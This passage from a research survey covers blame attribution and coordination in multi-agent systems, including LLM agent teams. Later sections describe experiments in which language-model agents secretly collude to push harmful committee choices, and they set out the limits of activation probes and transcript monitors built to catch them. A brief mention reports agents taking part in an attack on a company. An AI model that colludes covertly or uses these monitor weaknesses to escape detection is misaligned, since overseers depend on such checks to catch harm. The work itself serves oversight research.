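Agent 1's response would be harmful by itself but is harmless when combined with agent 0's move. A researcher who measured only the total would conclude that agent 0's choice had no consequences.

These comparisons concern one particular event, as does work on actual causation. That work usually starts from the "but for" test used in law, under which an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. When any two of three robots are enough, no robot passes this test. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed definitions that also count an action as a cause, roughly, if the outcome would have depended on it after some permitted change to the circumstances. Robot 1 then counts as a cause, because its help with the cart would have been necessary if robot 2 had been idle.

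Hana Chockler and Halpern turned this into a degree of responsibility, $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of changes needed before the outcome depends on the agent. The three methods disagree about both carts:

| Score for each robot | Removal | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two of three are enough | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| The cart needs both of two | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

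Degrees of responsibility don't have to add up to 1. Two people who were each essential to a theft can both be fully responsible for it, whereas the shares of a team bonus can't add up to more than the bonus. The appropriate method therefore depends partly on what the number is for.

Deciding which changes to permit is harder with learning agents. For example, a change might keep agent 1 in B while agent 0 moves there, even though agent 1's policy would have taken it to A. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) studied this problem in teams whose members see only part of the state. They argue that some well-known definitions of a cause can give counter-intuitive results, and propose one that accounts for how the agents' actions depend on each other.

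### Finding the error in a language-model team

Most recent work on attribution concerns teams of language models that have failed at a task, such as answering a question by searching the web. These teams leave a written log, and a developer wants to know which entry to blame. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define a decisive error as a mistake by agent $i$ at step $t$ whose correction would turn the failure into a success. If there are several, they blame the earliest:

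$$(i^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t)\,:\,\Delta_{i,t} = 1} t$$

where $\Delta_{i,t}$ is 1 if the error is decisive and 0 otherwise. The definition also adjusts every later action "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this would make the first mistake in any log decisive, even a harmless one, because all the later mistakes would disappear along with it.

In practice, three experts decided which agent and step to label as responsible for each of 184 failures from 127 teams. The labelling took each expert between 23 and 31 hours. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those cases by discussion. The resulting benchmark, Who&When, scores a diagnosis by whether it names the labelled agent (agent-level accuracy) and the labelled step (step-level accuracy). *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that naming the agent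 is easier than naming the step, because an agent may act many times and a diagnosis can pick the wrong one of its steps.

Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to diagnose the failures. Its best agent-level accuracy, 53.5%, came when it was shown the whole log at once, and its best step-level accuracy, 14.2%, came when it was shown one step at a time. Later methods are considerably more accurate. The table separates teams that an algorithm assembled, whose logs have at most ten steps, from a hand-built team, whose logs can exceed 100 steps.

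| Method | Agent, assembled teams | Step, assembled teams | Agent, hand-built team | Step, hand-built team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole log, given the right answer | 54.3% | 12.5% | 55.2% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o, step by step, given the right answer | 35.2% | 25.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% |
| CHIEF | 76.8% | 52.0% | 77.6% | 29.3% |

*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIEF, which has a language model divide the log into subtasks, describe a correct result for each, and work backwards from the failure. CHIEF sets aside errors that an agent inherited from another agent and errors that the team later corrected. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) reports higher step-level accuracy than CHIEF on both kinds of team, though both methods become worse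 at identifying the agent at fault on some of the longer logs.

Newer models alone have not solved the problem. *ReCast* (2026) repeats the step-by-step method with three 2026 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, and reports accuracies between about 11% and 32% across two benchmarks.

Part of the difficulty is that Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it had been shown. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, estimate that this makes at least 21% of its cases impossible to diagnose reliably. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failures with complete records of every input. With the correct answer supplied, their best method for reading these records identified the right agent 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time. Without the inputs and the description of the system, the figures fell to 54% and 17%. Letting the method rerun parts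 of the log gave 66.7% and 33.3%, only slightly better than reading the full records.

Errors near the start were especially hard to find in one of the three systems. In Magentic-One, the hand-built team that Who&When also uses, step-level accuracy was 8% for errors in the first third of the log and 52% for those in the last third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may have no visible effect until much later.

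### The first error or the missed correction

The two benchmarks also differ in which agent they blame. Suppose a team has to find the year a museum opened. At step 3, a research agent reports the wrong year. At step 5, a checking agent, whose job is to compare the year with the source, approves it. At step 6, a writing agent submits the answer.

Zhang and colleagues attribute a failure to the earliest step whose correction would have led to success. Here that is step 3, so the research agent is responsible. Chen and colleagues attribute a failure to the point at which it became inevitable. The team could still have recovered at step 4, so under their rule the checking agent is responsible for failing to catch the error at step 5. Without a checking agent, step 3 would be the responsible step under both rules.

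If a team failed in this way 100 times, one rule would attribute all 100 failures to the research agent, and the other rule would attribute them all to the checking agent. Which agent a developer repaired would depend on the rule, and a diagnostic method that was perfect by one rule would score zero by the other. Blaming the earliest error also means that a checking agent that approves everything is never blamed, while blaming the missed correction excuses a research agent that is wrong every day, as long as another agent was supposed to notice its errors.

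Even without a checking agent, it can be unclear where one agent's job ends and another's begins. Wang and colleagues describe a team that had to find a place within a five-minute walk. The directing agent noted the limit at step 14, the web-searching agent overlooked it at step 16, and the failure became visible at step 19. The fault may be the searcher's, or the director may have failed to pass the limit on clearly. CHIEF has a fixed rule for teams that get stuck in a loop. The director is at fault if it repeated the same instruction after an error, and the agent carrying out the work is at fault if the director tried new approaches that also failed.

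The museum failure needed both errors, so it has the same structure as the cart that needs two robots. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, analyses such a case by rerunning a log from a chosen step and letting the agent decide again. If the other error stays in place, redoing either step prevents the failure, so each step seems fully responsible and the two effects add up to about 2. If the other step is also redone, the failure will often disappear anyway, so both effects shrink towards 0. The Shapley value assigns half of the responsibility to each step.

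Shah tested this on a simulated process in which he knew the true causes. The failure required errors at two steps, and the published total implies that each step, when redone, had a 30% chance of going wrong again. The failure then happens with probability $0.3^2 = 0.09$ if both steps are redone, 0.3 if only one is, and 1 if neither is. Each step's Shapley value is therefore

$$\tfrac12\big[(0.3 - 0.09) + (1 - 0.3)\big] = 0.455$$

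His program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 from samples, and about 0 for a third step that played no part. The calculation divides blame among the steps of one run, but it would also work for agents if a coalition included all of an agent's steps. It has not yet had a comparable test on real failures, where the true shares are unknown.

To find a single step, Shah instead chooses the latest step at which deciding again still makes a clear difference. He does this because redoing an early step also means redoing every later one, which can make an irrelevant early step seem important. In the museum example, the chosen step is the checking agent's approval.

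### Judging a diagnosis by whether it repairs the run

A developer may not need to settle who was to blame if a proposed correction works. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, score diagnoses in this way, using single agents that handle refunds, recalls and damage reports for a simulated shop. A diagnosing model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action $a'$ at one step $t$. The researchers restore the simulation to that point, insert the new action and let the original agent continue five times. They then do the same with the agent's original action $a_t$:

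$$\hat\rho(t, a') = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t, a_t)$$

where $Y_j$ is 1 if continuation $j$ succeeds and 0 if it fails. The subtraction is important. When they restarted runs from a random step without correcting anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded, and a careless test would have credited those successes to the diagnosis.

The best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, improved the success rate by 51.3 percentage points on 62 failures. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking is weak evidence of which models are better. Five of the failures were not resolved by any model.

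The results also show that repairing a run can be very different from agreeing on a label. Canale and Soulis treated the step that most of the other models chose as the correct label. GPT-6 Astra matched this label most often, on 87% of the failures, but ranked eighth at repairing them. They also cite Naagarajan and Streif, who found that always blaming the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time on some earlier benchmarks. But when Canale and Soulis made GPT-6.1 Sol intervene only at the last step, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1.

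A successful repair does not identify a unique cause, because different repairs can work on the same failed run. In one such run, an email to a customer about compensation was missing or incomplete. Seven models proposed a new email at step 43, and all five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five for the original action. Two other models had the agent look up an order at step 34, and three of five continuations succeeded, compared with none for the original action. Canale and Soulis acknowledge that their score rewards an effective intervention, which need not be the earliest cause.

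The method may be harder to apply to teams. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Who Broke the System?* that altering one step also changes the later prompts, tool results and coordination, so the action that seems to cause the failure can vary from one rerun to the next. Comparing several reruns with and without the correction would reduce the effect of chance, but a correction might still work only because of how one particular set of teammates responds.

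### Joint causes and places to intervene

Some outcomes arguably have only a joint cause. For example, one pair of robots may be able to move a cart only by working together, while in another pair each robot delivers half of a load alone. If each pair's outcome is worth 1, every robot has a Shapley value of 1/2. But removing one robot reduces the first pair's outcome to 0 and the second pair's to 1/2. Shapley values don't show this difference because they split the joint part evenly and add it to each robot's individual part. *MACIE* (Weinberg, 2025) keeps some of this information by reporting a separate measure of synergy alongside the agents' Shapley values.

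In some failures, it may also be wrong to say that any agent made a mistake. A research agent that is right 95% of the time may be doing its job well, and the fault may lie in a design that assigned nobody to check its work. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 1,600 logs from language-model teams, which found that poor coordination and flawed system design did as much harm as errors by individual models.

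Individual shares become even less informative in very large groups. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. In a hypothetical case where 700 identical agents contribute to an outcome that any 600 of them could have produced, each agent's removal score is 0, its Shapley value is 1/700 and its degree of responsibility is 1/101. All three are correct by their own definitions, but none would help anyone decide what to change.

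However, preventing the next failure requires changing something specific. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of language-model teams, that attribution has limited practical value unless people can act on it. A developer can sometimes prevent a failure by changing something other than its cause. In the museum example, improving either the research agent or the checking agent would prevent the failure, so the developer can choose whichever is easier to improve. A better checking agent might also catch other agents' errors.

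This freedom depends on how the errors combined. If both errors were necessary for the failure, correcting either one prevents it. If either error was enough to cause the failure by itself, correcting only one won't prevent it, just as removing one of three robots has no effect on the cart. A developer who suspects two steps can tell these cases apart by rerunning the log with no correction, with each correction alone, and with both together.

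## How to tell real coordination from the appearance of it

Rerunning a log can show that a failure required two errors, but not that the agents who made them were working together. A group can produce an orderly result even if none of its members takes notice of the others.

Suppose that ten agents choose between A and B at every step, and that half of all their choices are A. At least three very different groups fit this average:

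| Group | One agent's choices | Number choosing A at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent tosses its own coin | A half the time | Varies, and is exactly five on 25% of steps |
| Five always choose A and five never do | Always A or never A | Always five |
| One shared coin decides for everyone | A half the time | Ten or none |

An operator who assumes that every agent mixes evenly might switch off five of them to save money. In the first group, the remaining five would still choose A half the time, but in the second, none would choose A if the operator had switched off the five that always did. Inferring what individuals do from a group average is a mistake that sociologists call the ecological fallacy. It is also a mistake to infer what a group does from one agent's record. That record looks the same in the first group as in the third, although the agents in the first almost never all agree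 and those in the third always do.

The second group also shows that "coordination" can mean two things. Its agents split evenly at every step, but each might be following a fixed habit. Someone explaining the group as a whole could call this coordination, because the even split is stable and the team may depend on it. An individualist could answer that there are only ten habits that training happened to fit together. Both descriptions are accurate, so anyone who claims that a team coordinates should specify whether the agents respond to one another while they act or only have habits that match.

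### A score for responding to a partner

Instantaneous coordination is a measure that Natasha Jaques and colleagues introduced and Grupen adapted. It is the mutual information between one agent's action and another agent's next action:

$$I(a^i_t;\, a^j_{t+1}) = \sum_{a^i_t,\; a^j_{t+1}} p(a^i_t, a^j_{t+1}) \log_2 \frac{p(a^i_t, a^j_{t+1})}{p(a^i_t)\, p(a^j_{t+1})}$$

The fraction compares how often two actions occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated. Suppose agent 0 tosses a coin at each step to decide between left and right. If agent 1 always repeats agent 0's last move, the score is 1 bit. If agent 1 repeats it on 90% of steps and does the opposite on the rest, the score is 0.53 bits. If agent 1 ignores agent 0, the score is zero.

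Agents with fixed habits also score zero. If agent 0 always goes to region A and agent 1 always goes to region B, neither action varies, so neither helps predict the other. The measure therefore only reflects whether agents respond to each other, and it can mislead even about that.

Grupen used it in a pursuit game. Pursuers chase an evader across a flat plane where an agent that leaves on one side comes back on the opposite side. At every step, each agent picks a heading and moves at its top speed. The pursuers receive a reward of 50 for a capture and lose 0.1 at each step without one. The evader follows a fixed rule rather than learning. The rule steers it away from the pursuers and, where possible, through the widest gap between them. The pursuers are no faster than the evader, so they cannot catch it just by running after it. They cannot send messages, and each can learn about a teammate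 only from the teammate's position.

Pursuers that start with random policies almost never catch the evader, so they have almost no reward to learn from. Grupen therefore gave each agent experience of successful solo behaviour first, then started team training with pursuers faster than the evader and gradually slowed them down. The resulting teams could catch an evader that moved twice as fast as they did. All the strategies he compared them with, some learned and some hand-written, failed once the pursuers' speed dropped below 80% of the evader's.

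The trained teams' instantaneous coordination averaged 0.375 bits per step, compared with at most 0.15 bits for the other strategies. It rose as the pursuers became slower, which is when they most needed each other. Grupen concluded that the teams had learned to rely heavily on the information in one another's positions.

### Phantom coordination

Grupen also describes "phantom coordination", in which pursuers score as coordinated even though each one chases the evader greedily, without regard for its teammates. This happens because they are all responding to the same evader.

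Suppose the evader is equally likely to be to the left or right of two greedy pursuers, and stays on the same side from one step to the next 90% of the time. Each pursuer moves towards it. Pursuer 0's move then matches pursuer 1's next move on 90% of steps, and the score is 0.53 bits. Agent 1 got the same score by copying agent 0, but here neither pursuer needs any information about the other.

Statistically, the remedy is to hold the common cause fixed. If $e_{t+1}$ is the evader's side when pursuer 1 moves, the greedy pursuers have

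$$I(a^0_t;\, a^1_{t+1} \mid e_{t+1}) = 0$$

because pursuer 1's move depends only on where the evader is. For the agent that copies its partner, holding the evader's side fixed makes no difference, and the score stays at 0.53 bits. A researcher has to be selective about what to hold fixed, though. The full state includes the teammate's position, so if the policies always take their most probable action, fixing the whole state gives a score of zero for every team, including one that really does coordinate.

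The pursuit game adds a complication because the evader reacts to the pursuers. If pursuer 0 approaches from the right, the evader may flee to the left, and pursuer 1 turns left to follow it. Pursuer 0 has caused pursuer 1's turn, but pursuer 1 would have made the same turn if the evader had gone left for some other reason. An experiment that forced pursuer 0 to move differently would therefore find an effect on pursuer 1 even if pursuer 1 were only following the evader. To test whether pursuer 1 responds to its teammate, a researcher would have to keep the evader in place and change only the teammate's position in pursuer 1's observation.

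Subtracting 0.15 from 0.375 therefore does not give 0.225 bits of real coordination, because the trained pursuers make the evader move differently, which changes how much of the score comes from chasing the same target. Their success against a much faster evader is better evidence of teamwork, because no other strategy managed it. Grupen also examined the pursuers' positions around the evader at capture and found formations that were structured but adjusted to the situation. This suggests that the pursuers were responding to something, though it may have been the evader rather than each other.

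### Messages that nobody uses

Agents that can send messages may appear to communicate when they do not. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) trained agents that could send messages to play simple games in which a table gives the payoff for each pair of actions. The messages revealed what the sender was about to do, but had no effect on the other agent or on the outcome. Lowe and colleagues distinguish positive signalling, in which messages depend on what the sender observes or does, from positive listening, in which messages change what the receiver does.

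Suppose Alice chooses A half the time and B half the time, and always sends "on" before A and "off" before B. Her messages carry 1 bit of information about her own actions, but Bob may still ignore them. Such a correlation can arise because the same network computes Alice's message and her action, so the factors that make it more likely to choose A can also affect which message it sends, even if neither agent benefits.

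Someone who studied only Alice's network would find a clear, consistent signal and might wrongly conclude that the pair communicates. Correlating her messages with Bob's actions wouldn't show that they communicate either, since both agents could be reacting to the same event. The direct test is to replace Alice's "on" message with "off" just before it reaches Bob. If his action probabilities don't change in any of the situations that come up in play, he isn't using the message.

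### Reading a group from its members' activations

When agents cooperate secretly, the transcript may show no sign of it. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, therefore looked at the activations of language-model agents. They wrote 50 scenarios in which a committee of four agents chooses between two options, such as which of two patients should receive a liver. In half of the runs, two agents had secret instructions to push the worse option and could talk privately beforehand. In the other half, all four were honest.

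The researchers trained a linear probe to separate colluders from honest agents, using activations from the middle layers of each model. The probe gives every agent a suspicion score. They then tried five ways of combining the evidence about individuals into a judgement about the group. With the scores sorted from highest, $s_{[1]}$, to lowest, $s_{[4]}$, two of these are

$$S_{\text{peak}} = s_{[1]}, \qquad S_{\text{split}} = \tfrac12\big(s_{[1]} + s_{[2]}\big) - \tfrac12\big(s_{[3]} + s_{[4]}\big)$$

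A committee with scores of 3, 3, 0 and 0 gets 3 from both formulas. A committee with one suspicious member, scoring 3, 0, 0 and 0, gets 3 from the first formula and 1.5 from the second. One of the other three methods measures how similar the agents' activations are, and the other two train a further classifier on the whole group.

The researchers trained the method on the committees, then tested it on other tasks. One set had six kinds of task, including code review, stock recommendations and news writing. Another was a blackjack game in which two of the four players secretly cooperated to count cards. The table shows the score of the best of the five methods in each case. As with the capture-the-flag probes, the score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), where guessing gives 0.5.

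| Model | Committees | Six other kinds of task | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.99 |

The blackjack result is the most impressive, because a Claude model that read the transcripts caught only 11 of the 20 collusion runs, even with examples to learn from. But the table makes the approach look better than it would be in practice, because the best method varies and an operator would have to choose one in advance. With GPT-OSS, for example, the split formula scored only 0.40 on blackjack. Rose and colleagues expected this, because no single test is known to be best for every number of colluders and every strength of signal. With eight agents instead of four, two of them colluding, the best score for Qwen3-32B on the six kinds of task fell from 0.88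 to 0.64. If an operator could accept false alarms on only 1% of honest runs, the best method would catch 38% of the collusion runs on those tasks. That figure is rough, because there were only 36 honest runs, so a 1% limit allows no false alarms.

The two formulas also provide little evidence about whether the suspicious agents are cooperating with each other. If a researcher grouped one colluder from a medical committee with another from a military one, the group score would be just as high, because both methods only combine separate findings about each member.

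### The instruction or the decision?

Every colluder in the committees had instructions to collude, and no honest agent did. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting the instructions, whatever the agent then decided. To guard against this, Rose and colleagues varied the wording, made some honest agents as forceful as the colluders, and gave all four agents an identical final request. They also trained a probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, and it failed, as it should. But the secret instructions stayed in the colluders' context, so they could affect every activation. Comparing honest agents with each other does not test for that. Rose and colleagues believe the probe detects how an agent understands its role, and acknowledge that they cannot verify this directly. Even if they are right, an agent can understand a role without accepting it.

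Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested this by adding agents that receive the instructions but refuse to follow them. They reused the 50 scenarios with committees of three to eight agents, mainly using Qwen3-14B, a smaller model. A refuser's prompt was the same as a colluder's, plus a note that the agent had decided not to collude.

A probe trained by the published method did no better than guessing at separating colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). Another published detector, AcMAS, flags agents whose activations differ from normal. When Mohsin and Rahman rebuilt it, it flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

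They then trained a new probe with refusers among its honest examples. It separated the two groups perfectly, but it could have done so by detecting the added note. So they removed the instructions, the note and the private messages from the context and scored the same public messages again. The AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0.61. When they repeated the test, it fell less, to 0.75 on a code-review task and to 0.77 and 0.80 with two larger models. Most, but not all, of the signal seems to have come from the removed text. The removal itself may also have lowered the AUROC, because the probe had never been trained on inputs without that text.

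To look for the decision, Mohsin and Rahman gave another set of agents the same instructions but made taking part optional. Of these agents, 1,802 joined and 560 refused. A probe trained to separate joiners from refusers cannot rely on the instructions, because both groups received them. The table compares this decision probe with the earlier one.

| AUROC for telling apart | Probe trained with refusers | Decision probe |
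|---|---|---|
| Colluders and refusers, full context | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders and refusers, instructions removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Agents free to choose, joiners and refusers | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Agents with a collusive goal trained into their weights and agents trained on honest replies | 0.995 | 0.93 |

The activations seem to carry some information about the decision, though not enough for a practical monitor. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best version of the decision probe caught 45% of collusion attempts before the vote, compared with 86% for the probe that relies mostly on the instructions. Adding more examples of joiners did not help. The decision probe's worst false alarms came from honest agents who had compared notes in private, so it may be detecting agreement more than deceit.

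The last row of the table comes from a test with no secret instructions. Mohsin and Rahman fine-tuned one copy of the model on replies from colluders and another on replies from honest agents that had worked together. Both probes could tell the copies apart, so they do not respond only to instructions. However, the test covered just ten scenarios, and the probes may have picked up traces of the style of the colluders' replies.

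Another experiment erased the direction that the probe uses from the colluders' activations, which reduced successful collusion from 41% to 26% of attempts. Erasing a random direction did not reduce it, and adding the probe's direction to refusers' activations did not make them collude. Mohsin and Rahman interpret this to mean that the probes mostly detect a collusive goal that the agent holds and has not refused, which would explain why agents that kept the goal but never acted on it still set off the alarm 59% of the time.

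Scoring after the vote can also inflate the results. A rule that only looks for votes for the colluders' option has an AUROC of 0.99 after the vote but detects nothing before it. For language models that read the public discussion, the AUROC was 0.97 after the vote and 0.67 before it. Mohsin and Rahman say that Rose and colleagues scored their committees after the vote. Rose and colleagues' own description is less clear, since in one place they average activations over the three rounds of discussion before the vote and in another they refer to the final phase. They did select runs by outcome, keeping only the 36 of 50 collusion runs in which both colluders voted as instructed and their messages showed coordination, so the committee results don't show how the probes would do on failed attempts.

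The closest Rose and colleagues come to an answer is a test in which agents were not told to collude. They used a task designed by Shi, Zhang and Yang, in which two agents approve or reject each other's work but a bug prevents them from sending enough of it to check. In 229 of 480 rounds, at least one agent counted as colluding, typically by approving work it could not verify. Of the five detection methods, the best had an AUROC of 0.73, another had 0.64, and three were at chance. Rose and colleagues call this partial transfer and add that some of the agents may simply have shown poor judgement. Mohsin and Rahman tried their own probe on episodes that Shi and colleagues had released. It was at chance, while a simple word-counting classifier reached 0.89 because the agents discussed the collusion openly. By contrast, in the parts of their own runs that Rose and colleagues examined, agents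 stated such reasoning in only 2 of the 229 rounds. These results do not yet show that a probe can reliably detect collusion that nobody asked for.

### Checks for a claim about a group

Each way of being misled suggests a check, though every check has its own weakness. The last column shows whether a positive result would favour explaining agents separately, explaining the group, or linking the two.

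| Check | What the researcher does | What can still pass | View it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent agents | Calculates the same score for agents that ignore each other | Fixed habits that fit together | Group |
| Shuffled pairings | Combines one agent's record with a partner's record from another episode | Agents reacting to the same event | Group |
| Swapped co-players | Pairs agents from separate training runs | Matching conventions, with nobody responding | Linked |
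| Intervention | Changes only what one agent registers about another | An agent confused by an unfamiliar value | Linked |
| Refusers | Gives the same instructions to agents that decline them | A detector that responds to signs of refusal | Individual |

The first two checks favour the group view because a team that passes them has a property that its members' separate records lack. If the team scores no higher than independent agents, the individualist's explanation is enough. The independent agents must face the same environment because a shared target can produce part of the score without coordination. Greedy pursuers chasing the same evader show how large that part is.

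Shuffling shows how much of a score comes from chance and from each agent's general tendencies. With eight possible headings, two unrelated pursuers would score about 0.035 bits over 1,000 steps because the sample is finite. But shuffling can't distinguish phantom coordination from real coordination. It gives the two greedy pursuers different evaders, so their score falls from 0.53 bits to almost zero, just as it would for agents that really respond to each other. Riedl's shuffles of the number-guessing groups have a similar limit, because all ten agents in a group receive the same feedback.

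With both co-player swaps and concept interventions, the researcher changes one agent's situation and measures the effect on the pair, so both methods suit the linked view. A fall in cross-play scores may only mean that the agents' fixed habits clash, as in the lever game, so the researcher also has to check whether an agent changes its behaviour for a new partner. Concept interventions are more specific, but they need access to the agent's internal estimates.

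Agents that refuse to take part offer a reason to study agents individually, because they let researchers test whether one agent's activations contain its own decision. If a probe could distinguish refusers from participants without relying on signs of refusal in the context, researchers could learn who was taking part by studying one network at a time. They would still need another check to show that the participants were acting together.

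Mohsin and Rahman's data allow a rough version of the first check on the committees themselves. They gave some agents the secret instructions but no private channel, and told them to act alone. All the instructed agents voted for the target in 43% of these episodes, and in 41% of the episodes with collusion. The two sets may not be perfectly matched, but the private conversations do not seem to have made the votes more successful. Each agent may just have been following its own instructions.

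Rose and colleagues considered defining collusion so that a group colludes only if its members would stop the harmful action once someone removed the messages between them. They adopted a weaker definition, based on observed communication and harmful actions, because researchers cannot always rerun events to check. They note that researchers can rerun the committees. If two agents vote for the worse option after a private conversation and still do so when a researcher closes the private channel, the conversation did not cause their votes.
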